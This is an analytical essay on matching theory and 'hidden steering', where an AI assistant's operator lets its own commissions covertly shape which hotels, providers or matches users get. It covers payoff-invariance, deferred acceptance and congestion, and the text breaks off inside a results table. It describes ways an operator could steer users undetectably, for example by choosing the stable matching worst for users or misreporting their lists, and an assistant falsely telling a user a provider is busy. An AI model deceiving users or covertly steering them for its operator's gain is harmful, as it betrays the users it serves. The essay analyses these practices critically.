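# Matching theory and hidden steering by AI assistants that choose services for their users

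## Assistants that choose services for their users, and what hidden steering means

Matching theory is the branch of economics that studies how to pair members of two groups, such as students and schools or doctors and hospitals, when each side has preferences about the other. AI assistants have started to pair users with services. When someone asks an assistant to book a hotel, its answer largely determines which hotel gets the guest. The company behind the assistant may earn more from some hotels than from others, and it often knows things about the hotels and the guest that they don't know about each other.

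In August 2026, Google began handling hotel bookings through AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Suppose a traveller wants a quiet room in Chicago for two nights. According to *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* (Byers, 2026), she describes her trip, gets a visual list of hotels with guest reviews, chooses one and asks AI Mode to complete the booking. A "Continue on Google" button appears next to the hotel chains and travel sites that have integrated with Google, including Hilton, Marriott, Booking.com and Expedia. She pays through Google Pay, and the hotel or travel site remains the seller. By November, Google seemed to be adding the button to hotel listings in ordinary search too, according to *Google Hotel Search Listings With Continue On Google To Book* (Schwartz, 2026).

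The traveller is the user. AI Mode is the assistant, the AI system that talks to her and recommends or selects a provider. Google is the operator, the company that runs the assistant and decides how it recommends. The hotels and travel sites are providers, a word that also covers anything else an assistant might send a user to, such as a shop, a software tool, another AI model, or an AI agent that carries out tasks by itself. The operator is easy to forget because the user only talks to the assistant. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) argues that most work on AI alignment looks at the user and the AI as a pair and leaves the company in the background, even though the company controls the system's behaviour and can revise it at any time.

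### What the operator knows

Private information means facts that one party knows and others do not. An operator can have private information about users, providers and its own gain from each match.

The operator may know users' budgets, past searches and earlier conversations. Byers told PhocusWire, a travel trade publication, that Google gives booking partners only the data relevant to the booking, and nothing from the traveller's earlier searches or conversation with AI Mode. OpenAI has a similar policy for the ads it began testing in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it picks ads using the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats, and advertisers see neither. Both policies are good for privacy, but they also leave the operator as the only party that can see both sides of the market.

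An operator may know things about providers, such as which hotels cancel bookings or draw complaints. The traveller would learn some of this by staying there, but too late for this trip.

The assistant's own gain from a match is the revenue it brings in minus its cost. This gain might be a commission, the margin on an in-house product, or the saving from running a smaller model. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) uses the example of shopping sites that charge sellers a fraction of the sale price and so profit more when a user buys a more expensive version of the same product. Users are very unlikely to discover these gains from experience. For example, a hotel guest finds out whether the room is quiet, but not what the hotel paid for the booking.

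### From recommending to routing

An assistant that *recommends* names one provider or a few and leaves the decision to the user. For example, the ChatGPT apps that Radisson and Motel 6 launched in July 2026 stop at discovery, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment*. The article cites research by the consultancy Accenture in which only 9% wanted an AI to buy for them. An assistant that *ranks* puts providers in order, and the order matters a good deal because people tend to click on whatever is near the top. An assistant that *selects* commits the user to a provider, or nearly so. Amazon's Alexa, when asked to buy batteries, puts one pack in the cart and waits for the user to say "order it now".

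*Routing* means passing the task to another model, tool or agent, and the user may never learn that there was a choice. In tests for Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), reporters connected the Booking.com, Expedia and Viator apps to ChatGPT. ChatGPT at first replied that it could not use them, and called them only after more prompting. Anthropic's Claude used its travel apps with little difficulty. A travel company can make its app available inside an assistant and still get no customers from it.

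An operator's interest in the outcome can influence the assistant at any of these points, so "recommendation" has to cover whatever the assistant names, ranks, picks or calls, and also what it leaves out.

### Why one spoken answer is hard to check

Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, put 1,000 shopping requests to Alexa and typed the same requests into Amazon's Indian website at the same moment. The website returned a ranked list, while Alexa offered a single product, usually with a short reason such as "a top result". For about 68% of the requests, the website ranked at least one product above Alexa's choice, which someone shopping by voice would have had no way to notice.

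Speech makes the problem worse. Munz, in *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, compares it to hearing a waiter recite the specials instead of reading them on a menu, because the listener has to remember the first dish while hearing the last. Listening is hardest when the facts mean little without a comparison. For example, it is easier to judge whether a dictionary with 20,000 entries is large after learning that another has 10,000. In the fifteen experiments of *Not-so Easy Listening*, listeners chose the recommended item more often than readers did. *The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* also found, in five experiments with 6,103 adults, that people follow recommendations more when they hear them, and that it made no difference whether the voice was human or automated. Listeners in *Not-so Easy Listening* also put off choosing more often, which does not favour the operator.

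A written answer can have the same defect. Liu (2026) observes in *TourMart* that travel sites have been replacing ranked lists with assistants that compress a page of options into a sentence of advice, which leaves no separate listing to label "sponsored". Operators can design against this. For example, ChatGPT has shown products side by side with prices and reviews since March 2026 (OpenAI, *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users can also ask for a comparison, which was enough to remove the bias toward sponsored products in all twelve models in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). But the assistant still chooses which options to include in the comparison.

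### Payoff-invariance and hidden steering

A recommendation is payoff-invariant if it would stay the same when the amounts that providers pay or cost the operator change. Let *x* stand for everything that affects how good each option is for the user, including the price she pays, and let *g* list what the operator gains from each option. The operator's rule produces a recommendation *r*(*x*, *g*), which is payoff-invariant if *r*(*x*, *g*) = *r*(*x*, *g*′) for every other possible list of gains *g*′. Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, and the equality then has to hold for the probability of each answer.

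Hidden steering is letting the operator's own gain change what the assistant recommends, in a way that the operator has not disclosed and the user cannot see. The natural baseline for measuring this change is a list *g*₀ in which the operator gains the same from every option. The options must include booking nothing, because an operator that earns equal commissions from all hotels still gains by talking someone into a trip. Disclosure should mean that the user knows, before she acts, that the operator's gain affects this kind of choice and in which direction.

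An example shows how the two definitions differ. Two hotels, the Harbour and the Station, have rooms. Net of price, the Harbour is worth $50 to the traveller and the Station $44. The Harbour pays the operator a $20 commission for a booking, and the Station pays $36. Suppose the operator scores each hotel by its net value to the traveller plus a fraction *w* of the commission, and recommends the hotel with the higher score.

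| Weight on commission | Harbour's score | Station's score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 | 50 | 44 | Harbour |
| *w* = 1/4 | 55 | 53 | Harbour |
| *w* = 1/2 | 60 | 62 | Station |

With *w* = 1/2, the commission moves the traveller to the Station. She loses $6 of value and the operator gains $16. If nobody told her, this is hidden steering. With *w* = 1/4, she still gets the Harbour, as she would with equal commissions, so the operator has not steered her this time. But the recommendation isn't payoff-invariant, because if the Station raised its commission to $48, its score would rise to 56 and it would win. Inspecting one recommendation at a time could miss this rule.

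It also matters how far back the imagined change in payments reaches. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) distinguishes a system that learns a biased model from one that learns an unbiased model and adds the bias when it answers. An operator could train on data that favours its best-paying partners and then ignore commissions when answering requests. Changing the commissions on the day of the request would not change the recommendation, so it would pass as payoff-invariant. To catch this, the test must ask whether the operator would have built the same rule if the payments had been different. That test is better in principle but much harder for an outsider to run.

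### Error, persuasion and wider notions of steering

Some of an assistant's mistakes would happen even if commissions changed, and these aren't steering. On its help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, OpenAI gives the example of a user who dislikes clowns, and so gets no clown costumes for her dog, but might have been open to one. ChatGPT's skipping of apps in Skift's tests looks like the same kind of mistake, because nothing in the tests connects it to anyone's pay. The Alexa figure of 68% doesn't establish steering either, because Alexa may have used a different or cruder measure of relevance. The distinction is less clear if an operator quickly fixes the errors that cost it money and leaves the profitable ones alone. The remaining errors then depend on the operator's gain, even if no one wrote a rule to make them do so.

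Persuasion is separate from steering. An assistant can praise the hotel that is best for the traveller without steering, and leaving the Harbour off the list can steer the traveller without any persuasion. Liu's *TourMart* test partly mixes the two. It holds the traveller and the travel package fixed, and compares a message from a model told it is selling for margin with a plain factual template. The template removes both the sales talk and the commission, so the difference between the messages includes ordinary salesmanship. A strict test of payoff-invariance would keep the sales instructions and change only who pays what.

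Other definitions in the literature are broader. *CAVEAT* (2026), a benchmark for AI shopping agents, defines "commercial steering" as marketplace-visible design, ranking, pricing and other mechanisms that push a shopper towards outcomes the platform or seller favours. Unlike hidden steering, this includes a countdown timer that everyone can see, or a seller's tricks that earn the operator nothing.

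### Five cases

The first case is a labelled advertisement. Payment determines whether it appears, so it fails payoff-invariance, but it is not hidden steering because the user knows it is an ad. The answer next to it needs a separate check. OpenAI says that ads in ChatGPT are clearly labelled, separate from the answer and do not influence it. The last claim is that the answer is payoff-invariant, which a user cannot confirm from the screen. As Lange points out, users cannot independently verify that a system is operating in their interests.

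Suppose the operator uses commissions only to break ties. If two hotels suit the traveller equally well, she loses nothing when the one that pays the higher commission gets the booking. The operator's gain still affects the recommendation, so whether this is hidden steering depends on what she was told. Lange probably wouldn't rule it out for being harmless, since on his account a company can breach its obligations to users without harming them. The operator also decides what counts as a tie. If it rounds its scores to the nearest ten dollars, hotels worth $54 and $46 to the traveller both round to $50, and the commission decides between them even though one is worth $8 more to her.

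A similar case arose with Instant Checkout, which OpenAI introduced in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025). It let users buy without leaving the chat, and merchants paid OpenAI a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee did not influence product results. It also said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, to improve the user's experience. That may well be the reason, since a quicker purchase benefits the user. But OpenAI also earned its fee through Instant Checkout, and only OpenAI could know whether it would have used the feature in ranking if there had been no fee. In March 2026 OpenAI returned to merchants' own checkouts, and the ranking factors on its help page no longer include Instant Checkout.

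Silently switching a user to a cheaper model is hidden steering if the operator does it to save money, even when the cheaper model does the job just as well. Operators have good reason to consider running costs, since otherwise they would send every trivial question to their most expensive model. The definition allows this if they disclose it, for example by saying "we use a smaller model for simple questions, because it costs us less". A notice that "models may vary" would not be enough, because users couldn't tell from it which choices benefit the operator.

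Whether a default to the operator's own service counts as hidden steering depends on what the user was told, and showing the brand is not enough. When Dash and colleagues asked Alexa for a hiking backpack, it picked one from AmazonBasics, Amazon's own brand, and called it "Amazon's Choice". Amazon explains that label as "highly rated, well-priced products available to ship immediately". The claim about ratings held up, since all 662 products that Alexa chose under the label averaged at least four stars out of five. But more than one backpack may meet that standard, and a shopper who recognises the brand still can't tell whether Amazon's ownership of it decided the choice. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating assistants as fiduciaries, who must act in someone else's interest, as doctors and trustees must. Such an assistant would at least have to disclose the conflict of interest.

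Finally, the traveller may get her second choice because her first is full. This is not steering, however little she was told, as long as the hotel really is full and the operator gave out the rooms without regard to its own gain. If two travellers want the last room at the Harbour, an operator could give it to whichever of them would otherwise book the hotel that pays the operator less. The other traveller would be told that no rooms were left, just as she would if the operator had ignored its own gain.

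At this point the operator is assigning many users to many providers with limited capacity, as well as giving advice. Matching theory was developed to solve this assignment problem. It has strong results about which assignments will be stable and when people can safely state their true preferences, but it usually assumes the matchmaker is a clearinghouse that follows its published procedure and has no stake in the outcome. The question is which of those guarantees still hold when the matchmaker knows more than either side and has a stake in the outcome, and whether users could ever tell if it broke its own rules.

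## Stable matching: what it guarantees and what it assumes

Matching theory grew out of a problem in college admissions. A college has to guess how many of its offers applicants will accept, and an applicant may worry that telling a college it is her third choice will hurt her chances. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 2013; reprint of a 1962 paper) gave a procedure that avoids the guessing. Each applicant and each college submits one ranked list, and the procedure uses the lists to assign applicants to colleges.

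### Matchings and blocking pairs

The model has a set of users and a set of providers, and for now each provider can serve only one user. Each user ranks the providers she would accept from best to worst, without ties, and each provider ranks the users it would accept in the same way. A matching μ assigns each user at most one provider and each provider at most one user, so that for any user *u* and provider *s*, μ(*u*) = *s* exactly when μ(*s*) = *u*.

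A user *u* and a provider *s* form a blocking pair if *u* prefers *s* to her match μ(*u*) and *s* prefers *u* to its match μ(*s*). Either match can be empty, so a provider with a free place forms a blocking pair with any acceptable user who prefers it to her match. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair and nobody in it would rather be unmatched.

A matching is stable if no user and service would both prefer each other to the matches they were given. Suppose the assistant books a traveller into one hotel, but she would have preferred another, and that hotel would rather have her than the guest the assistant sent. The matching is unstable, because she and the hotel can deal directly without the assistant. Stability is a fairly modest property, since a stable matching can still leave most users unhappy.

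Stability seems to help a matching scheme survive. Manea (2016), in *Matching Theory*, lists eight British schemes for placing new doctors, which the economist Alvin Roth had studied in 1991. Both stable schemes were still in use, while four of the six unstable ones had closed. This is a small sample. A hospital and a new doctor can also probably find each other more easily than a user can find a provider that her assistant never mentioned, so an assistant's operator might be able to keep using an unstable matching for longer than a medical board could.

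### Deferred acceptance

Gale and Shapley's procedure is called deferred acceptance. With users proposing, it runs as follows:

1. Each user proposes to the first provider on her list.
2. Each provider holds the best acceptable proposal it has received and rejects the others. Holding a proposal is not a commitment.
3. Each rejected user proposes to the next provider on her list. Providers compare the new proposals with the one they are holding, keep the best and reject the rest.
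4. When no rejected user has anyone left to propose to, each provider accepts the user it is holding.

In practice nobody proposes anything. The participants hand in their lists and a computer does the rest.

*Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (Roth, 2007) gives an example, retold here with new names, of how one rejection can lead to others. Nina, Omar and Pia each want a builder for the same week, and each builder can take one job.

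| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | Bell | Archer | Cole |
| Omar | Archer | Bell | Cole |
| Pia | Archer | Bell | Cole |
| Archer | Nina | Omar | Pia |
| Bell | Pia | Nina | Omar |
| Cole | Nina | Omar | Pia |

In round one, Nina proposes to Bell, while Omar and Pia propose to Archer. Archer holds Omar's proposal and rejects Pia's. Pia then proposes to Bell, who prefers her to Nina and rejects Nina. Nina proposes to Archer, who prefers her to Omar and rejects Omar. Omar proposes to Bell, who prefers Pia and rejects Omar. In round five, Omar proposes to Cole, who has no other proposal, and the procedure stops. Nina is matched with Archer, Pia with Bell and Omar with Cole.

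The procedure always stops, because the lists are finite and no user proposes to the same provider twice. When *n* users and *n* providers all find each other acceptable, Gale and Shapley give a limit of *n*² − 2*n* + 2 rounds. For three users the limit is five rounds, which the builders example reaches.

The result is also stable. Suppose Omar prefers another provider to the one he ended up with. He worked down his list from the top, so he must have already proposed to that provider and been rejected, either because it finds him unacceptable or because it had someone it preferred. If it finds him unacceptable, they can't form a blocking pair. If it had someone it preferred, it still does at the end, because a provider only replaces the user it is holding with one it likes more, so they can't form a blocking pair in this case either. No one ends up with an unacceptable match, because users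 never propose to providers they would refuse and providers never hold users they would refuse. A stable matching therefore exists for every possible set of lists.

A stable matching can be worse for users than an unstable one, though. If Nina and Pia swapped builders, both would have their first choice, and Omar would still have Cole. But Archer would then prefer Omar to Pia, and Omar would prefer Archer to Cole, so Archer and Omar would form a blocking pair.

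### One market with three stable matchings

A market can have more than one stable matching. In the standard example, also from the 1962 paper, three users (u1, u2 and u3) each want one place at one of three providers (s1, s2 and s3).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | s1 | s2 | s3 |
| u2 | s2 | s3 | s1 |
| u3 | s3 | s1 | s2 |
| s1 | u2 | u3 | u1 |
| s2 | u3 | u1 | u2 |
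| s3 | u1 | u2 | u3 |

Each user has a different first choice of provider, so they don't compete for the same one. But each provider ranks last the user who ranks it first. There are six ways to fill all the places.

| Matching | What u1, u2, u3 get | What s1, s2, s3 get | Blocking pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1–s1, u2–s2, u3–s3 | First choice each | Third choice each | None |
| u1–s2, u2–s3, u3–s1 | Second choice each | Second choice each | None |
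| u1–s3, u2–s1, u3–s2 | Third choice each | First choice each | None |
| u1–s1, u2–s3, u3–s2 | First, second, third | Third, first, second | u3 and s1 |
| u1–s2, u2–s1, u3–s3 | Second, third, first | First, second, third | u2 and s3 |
| u1–s3, u2–s2, u3–s1 | Third, first, second | Second, third, first | u1 and s2 |

The matching that gives every user her first choice is stable because no user wants to move, and the one that gives every user her last choice is stable because every provider has its own first choice. In the middle matching, each user would prefer her first choice, but that provider ranks her third and already has its second choice, so it would not switch.

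Deferred acceptance ends here after one round whichever side proposes, but every user gets her first choice if the users propose and her last choice if the providers do.

More generally, when users propose, every user does at least as well as in any other stable matching. Call a provider *possible* for a user if some stable matching pairs them, and suppose a provider rejects a user for whom it is possible. Let the first such rejection be s rejecting u because it prefers v. No provider possible for v has rejected her yet, so she prefers s to every other provider possible for her. In a stable matching that pairs u with s, v would therefore have someone she likes less than s, or no one. Since s also prefers v to u, v and s would form a blocking pair, so the matching would not be stable. Hence no provider ever rejects a user for whom it is possible.

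The stable matching that is best for users is the worst one for every provider, and vice versa. In his survey, Roth traces this result to the mathematician John Conway. Choosing which side proposes therefore means choosing which side to favour. Gale and Shapley favoured the applicants because they believed that "the colleges exist for the students rather than the other way around".

### How much room this leaves the operator

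Stability depends only on what users and providers want, so it doesn't limit how the operator chooses among stable matchings. Suppose each provider in the three-user market pays the operator $30 for its first-choice user, $20 for its second choice and $10 for its third. The operator earns $30 in total from the matching that is best for users, $60 from the middle one and $90 from the one that is worst for users. It can choose the worst one for users and truthfully announce that the assignment is stable. If it would have chosen differently under a flat fee, its choice is not payoff-invariant, and if the users don't know about the payments, this is hidden steering. Announcing that users propose would not rule it out, because *Transparent matching mechanisms* (Möller, 2026) proves that participants can't detect a departure from that rule if the departure always produces stable results.

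The operator can't bring in extra bookings by switching between stable matchings, because exactly the same participants go unmatched in every stable matching, a theorem included in Roth's survey. Many markets may also have very few stable matchings to choose from. *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets* (Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno, 2017) studies large markets in which participants' preferences are random. With even one more participant on one side than on the other, the stable matching is essentially unique, and the side with fewer participants does very well. According to an earlier version (Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno, 2013), if there are *n* people on the short side and *n* + 1 on the long side, the short side's partners very probably have an average rank of at most 3 log *n* in every stable matching. For 1,000 users and 1,001 providers, that means users get about their twenty-first choice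 or better on average.

Adding a participant to the three-user market shows why. Suppose a fourth user, u4, wants s1, and s1 ranks her second, behind u2. Any matching that gives s1 someone other than u2 now has a blocking pair, u4 and s1. The only stable matching left gives u1, u2 and u3 their last choices and leaves u4 unmatched. Suppose instead that the added participant is a spare provider that would accept u1 and that u1 ranks just below s1. Any matching in which u1 doesn't get s1 then has a blocking pair, so only the users' best matching is stable.

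So the three-user market is a bad case, because its two sides are equal in number and have opposed tastes. An operator in a big market with random preferences would gain little by choosing among stable matchings. But real preferences aren't random, and an operator that handles millions of bookings could still benefit from the choice even if it affected only a small number of users.

### Whether it pays to be honest

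All of this takes the lists as given, but participants might do better by lying. A rule is strategy-proof for users if no user can get a provider she truly prefers by submitting a false list, whatever lists the others submit. Roth proved in *The Economics of Matching* (1982) that deferred acceptance has this property for the side that proposes, and the mathematicians Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved it independently.

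This is hard to see from the procedure, because a user's proposals can set off rejections that lead to her own. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2023) gives a description that makes it plain. To find Omar's builder, we first run deferred acceptance without him, with the builders proposing. Omar's menu is every builder who prefers him to the customer, if any, that builder ended up with. He gets his favourite from the menu. His own list doesn't affect the menu, so he can't do better than to rank the builders honestly. In this case, the run without Omar gives Archer to Nina and Bell to Pia and leaves Cole free. Archer prefers Nina to Omar and Bell prefers Pia, so the menu contains only Cole, and no list Omar could submit would get him anyone else.

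However, Omar could help Nina and Pia both get their first choice, without making himself worse off, by listing only Cole. Roth's survey points out that if money can change hands, Nina or Pia could pay him a penny to do this and all three would gain. Strategy-proofness protects against lies by one user at a time, and an assistant that submits lists for all three customers could arrange this without asking them.

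People often misreport their preferences even when honesty is their best strategy. *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (2015) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if, whenever a participant has to act, the worst possible outcome of honesty is at least as good as the best possible outcome of lying. The paper proves that, in general, no stable rule is obviously strategy-proof for either side of the market.

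Language models acting for people may do better. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, gave preference lists to agents built on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, five on each side of a market. The agents on the proposing side read a description of the rule and decided what list to submit. Under deferred acceptance, in the two markets that could be compared with an earlier experiment on people, about 95% of the agents' lists were honest, against roughly 55% of the people's. In every setting, at least 86% of the 100 runs produced a stable matching. When the researchers instead paired the agents at random to negotiate in words, no setting produced stable matchings in more than 60% of runs.

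That is encouraging for user-proposing procedures, but the agents were somewhat less honest when the same market involved jobs instead of schools or nurseries, even though the incentives were the same. Hoshino and colleagues also told each agent exactly what its principal wanted, so the results show that a model can pass on a known list honestly, but not whether it could work out the list from a conversation.

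### Roth's impossibility theorem

A stable matching rule can make it safe for either users or providers to report their preferences honestly, but Roth proved in 1982 that no stable rule can make it safe for both. His proof uses a market with three participants on each side, and the three-user market above also works as a proof.

Under any stable rule, someone in this example can gain by lying. When everyone is honest, the rule must produce one of the three stable matchings. If s1 doesn't get u2 in that matching, s1 can submit a list with only u2 on it. The providers' best matching is then the only stable one, so the rule must produce it, and s1 gets its first choice. If s1 does get u2 when everyone is honest, the matching is the providers' best, and u1 gets her last choice. She can then submit a list with only s1 on it, which makes the users' best matching, which she prefers, the only stable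 one.

Under deferred acceptance with users proposing, s1's lie sets off a chain of rejections. s1 rejects u1, who then displaces u2 at s2. u2 displaces u3 at s3. u3 proposes to s1, is rejected, and displaces u1 at s2. u1 then displaces u2 at s3, and u2 finally proposes to s1. All three users have moved from their first choice to their last because one provider shortened its list, even though the users were honest and the operator followed its announced rule exactly.

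In practice s1 would need to know a good deal about the other lists to try this. If it misjudged them, it could end up with nobody. *Singleton-Attainability and Transparent Access in Matching* (2026) reports a theorem, published by Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill in 2020, that stable rules allow no obvious manipulations. A lie is an obvious manipulation if it sometimes helps the liar and either its best possible result beats the best that honesty can bring or its worst possible result beats the worst that honesty can bring. The theorem is probably more reassuring about a guesthouse than about a hotel chain that can try different lists every day.

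In practice, most providers have several places. Roth reports in his survey that no stable rule makes honesty the best policy for every such provider, even if the providers propose. Tayfun Sönmez showed in 1997 that a provider can sometimes gain by understating how many places it has. Honesty is still the best policy for users who want one provider each, if the users propose.

An operator could remove every incentive to lie about preferences by giving up the guarantee of stability. It could take the users in a fixed order and give each her favourite among the providers still free. No user gains by lying, and neither does any provider, because the rule ignores providers' preferences. But a provider and a user may then prefer each other to their assigned matches, which gives them a reason to bypass the assistant.

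### The premises

These results rest on six premises, and an assistant puts each of them in doubt.

1. *Participants know their own preferences.* Users describe what they want in a sentence or two and have never tried most of the providers, so the assistant has to guess the rest. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) treats the filling of these gaps as an open question. In the simulated marriage market of *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026), language-model agents have no complete ranking to submit, because they form a view of a candidate only when they meet. The economist Qingmin Liu (2023), in *Matching with Incomplete Information*, notes that the usual models also leave out uncertainty about facts that matter to the participants, which would include how good a provider is.

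2. *Places are limited.* A software tool can serve nearly everyone who wants it, and then one user's choice takes nothing from another.

3. *Both sides have preferences.* Roth's 1982 paper sets aside problems such as assigning students to dormitories, since a dormitory doesn't care who lives in it. Many hotels hardly care either, as long as the guest pays. Their lists would be mostly ties, and the operator would decide how to break them.

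4. *The set of participants is fixed.* Users turn up one at a time and want an answer at once, whereas deferred acceptance keeps every proposal open until the last one is in. *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026), a thesis on online platforms, mostly uses static models too, and notes that participants in real markets act with an eye to what may come later.

5. *The matchmaker has no stake.* Operators may earn more from some matches than from others. The same thesis warns regulators that platforms maximise revenue, which does not always serve the market as a whole.

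6. *The announced rule is the rule run.* Users see a recommendation and can't see the process that produced it. If a language model does the matching itself, it may also make mistakes: *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (2025) found that the models of the time had trouble carrying out matching algorithms. An operator can avoid that problem by using ordinary code.

The sixth premise has been unreliable even for respected institutions. From 1952 the American match for new doctors used a procedure equivalent to deferred acceptance with hospitals proposing, but its organisers documented this poorly. When Elliott Peranson began work on a similar match in 1972, the published literature had led him to believe that the doctors' match used a different and unstable procedure. He discovered his mistake when he visited its office and asked the staff to work through some examples. They had recently computerised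 the match, and he told Roth he was "not sure anyone knew what the computer programs really did". In 1995 the match was accused of breaking a promise to use a rule that new doctors could not manipulate, and Möller notes that Roth and Peranson later confirmed the accusations.

The proofs do not use the fifth premise. Deferred acceptance gives the same result from the same lists whether or not the person running it has a stake. An operator's stake matters because the operator can choose which side proposes, or depart from the rule it announced. If its assistant writes the users' lists, the operator can also change the result through those lists. Suppose the operator runs user-proposing deferred acceptance faithfully in the three-user market, but its assistant reports that u1 will accept only s3. Then s3 takes u1 and rejects u3, who goes to s1, while u2 keeps s2. The result is stable for the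 submitted lists, so an auditor who checked the run against them would find nothing wrong, even though u1 got her last choice.

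## When limited capacity turns recommendation into matching

Whether an assistant needs matching theory depends on whether places are limited. If every provider can serve any number of users and accepts everyone who asks, the only stable matching gives each user her favourite provider, or none if she prefers that. A user with any other match would form a blocking pair with her favourite, because she prefers it and it would accept her. When every user has her favourite, nobody wants to move, so there is no blocking pair.

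In this case, deferred acceptance stops after one round because no provider rejects anyone. There is also only one stable matching, so the operator can't pick the one that pays it most, as it could in the three-user market. Matching theory therefore adds nothing to the advice "recommend the best". The difficulty is finding out which provider is best for this user and getting the operator to recommend it.

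This still holds if providers refuse some users but have unlimited room for the rest. Each user gets her favourite among the providers that would accept her, and the same proof works with this shorter list. Users compete only when giving a place to one takes it away from another.

### Where places run out

Software tools and most AI models are close to the simple case, although a model's provider may limit how many requests it answers per minute. Doctors' appointments, restaurant tables and human freelancers' time often run out. Freelancers also choose among the people who want them, as do landlords, employers and people on dating apps.

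A capacity limit causes little trouble if the assistant can see it. When a hotel publishes live availability, the assistant can stop recommending the hotel once the last room is booked. Congestion arises when users have to ask a provider and wait for an answer.

For example, suppose ten people each need a translator by Friday. After fees, Ada is worth $50 to each of them and Ben is worth $44. Ada has time for four jobs and Ben for six. If the assistant sends all ten people to Ada, she accepts four and turns down six. Those six then go to Ben, but the delay costs them $15 each, so they end up with $29 each. The total for all ten is $374. If the assistant had sent four people to Ada and six straight to Ben, the total would have been $464.

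The users who go straight to Ben do better than they would by joining the crowd. If a user's chance of getting Ada is *p*, asking her first is worth 50*p* + 29(1 − *p*), which is less than $44 whenever *p* is below about 71%. When all ten users ask her first, *p* is 40%.

*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in simulations of New York City's high school match. The city tells applicants how likely they are to get into each programme, and "High" means a chance of at least 99%. Using the lists students submitted in 2024–25, the researchers simulated recommending good nearby programmes to students with a High chance of getting in. When a fifth of these students put a recommended programme at the top of their lists, 7 of the 56 programmes admitted fewer than 80% of their High-chance applicants. When half did, 15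 programmes fell below 80%. The city had estimated the chances on the assumption that nobody would change their list in response.

Their remedy is to cap the number of students who get a recommendation for each programme. They lower the cap until at least 80% of High-chance applicants would still get in, and then spread the recommendations over as many students as possible. In the simulation where a fifth of students responded, this cut recommendations from 26,325 to 16,175 but raised the number of students placed in a recommended programme from 1,597 to 1,744.

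In a trial the following year, 16.4% of the 444 students whose families got recommendations by email applied to a recommended programme. In the control group, 10.5% applied to a programme they would have been recommended. No recommended programme rejected any of the 444. But with so few students, there would probably have been little congestion even without caps, so the trial is better evidence that families respond to recommendations than that the caps work.

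AI agents can crowd a provider even when nobody is directing them. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which fifty language-model agents chose among twenty carriers every day for a month. On the first day, up to 76% of the agents requested the same carrier. Mixing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made no clear difference, because all three companies' models favoured the same carrier. Showing the agents how much capacity each carrier had left that day reduced concentration by about a third and doubled the shippers' surplus. The agents had almost identical instructions, so real assistants would probably crowd less.

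### What to tell a user who gets her second choice

An operator can therefore be right to send a user to Ben. If Ada has no time left, the operator only needs to say so. If Ada will probably be fully booked before the user replies, the operator should tell the user the odds, because she may prefer to take the risk.

Sending a user to Ben is harder to justify when Ada is free and the operator is saving her for someone else. Suppose two people want Ada's last slot, which is worth $50 to each. Ben is worth $44 to the first but only $10 to the second, whose contract is outside Ben's field. Giving the slot to the second user raises their total from $60 to $94, but the first user loses $6, which she could avoid by writing to Ada herself. She should be able to find out that Ada is still free and that the assistant is keeping the slot for someone with fewer alternatives. If the assistant tells her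 that Ada is busy, it deceives her, even if the operator earns nothing from the lie.

That deception would not be hidden steering, because the operator's gain played no part in the choice. The operator can avoid hidden steering by ignoring its own gain when it rations places. Otherwise, it must tell the user, before she acts, that it earns more when she chooses Ben and that this can affect whom it sends to him; telling her only that Ada is in high demand would not be enough.

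Better information can also reduce the need for rationing. *Communication Requirements and Informative Signaling in Matching Markets* (Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, 2017) presents a procedure for job markets in which firms announce the qualifications they require and contact the workers they especially like. Firms raise their requirements as applications come in, and workers apply only where they have a realistic chance. If firms' tastes differ enough, this very probably leads to the stable matching that is best for workers. In a market with tens of thousands of participants, each needs only hundreds of interactions.

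### Limiting exposure on a dating app

The problem is severe on dating apps because the people they recommend have limited attention. For *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) worked with CoupLink, a Japanese app that has had over 1.5 million users. Men usually send the first "like". If the woman likes the man back, they can exchange messages, and the researchers call this a date. For each pair, CoupLink predicts the chance of a date by multiplying four probabilities: that he logs in, that he likes her, that she logs in, and that she likes him back. Its existing rule roughly shows each man the women with whom he has the highest chance of a date, so a few women who like almost everyone back are shown to a great many men.

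To measure the effect of this congestion, the researchers assume that a woman with several dates in a day picks one at random to pursue, which they call an *effective date*. If a woman's expected number of dates is μ, each date counts as (1 − e^(−μ))/μ of an effective date. One woman with three expected dates then has 0.95 effective dates, while three women with one expected date each have 1.90 in total.

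Their method, exposure-constrained deferred acceptance, limits the number of dates each woman can expect, whereas an ordinary capacity limit would restrict how many men see her. Because both sides rank each other by the same predicted chance of a date, the method can simply go through all the pairs from most to least likely to date. It recommends each pair unless the man has used up his daily recommendations or the woman has reached her limit.

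The researchers simulated the rules on CoupLink's predictions for about 8,000 men and 5,000 women in Kanto, the region around Tokyo. The results are per day.

| Rule | Dates per man | Effective dates per man | Chance that a man has a date | Chance that a woman has a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
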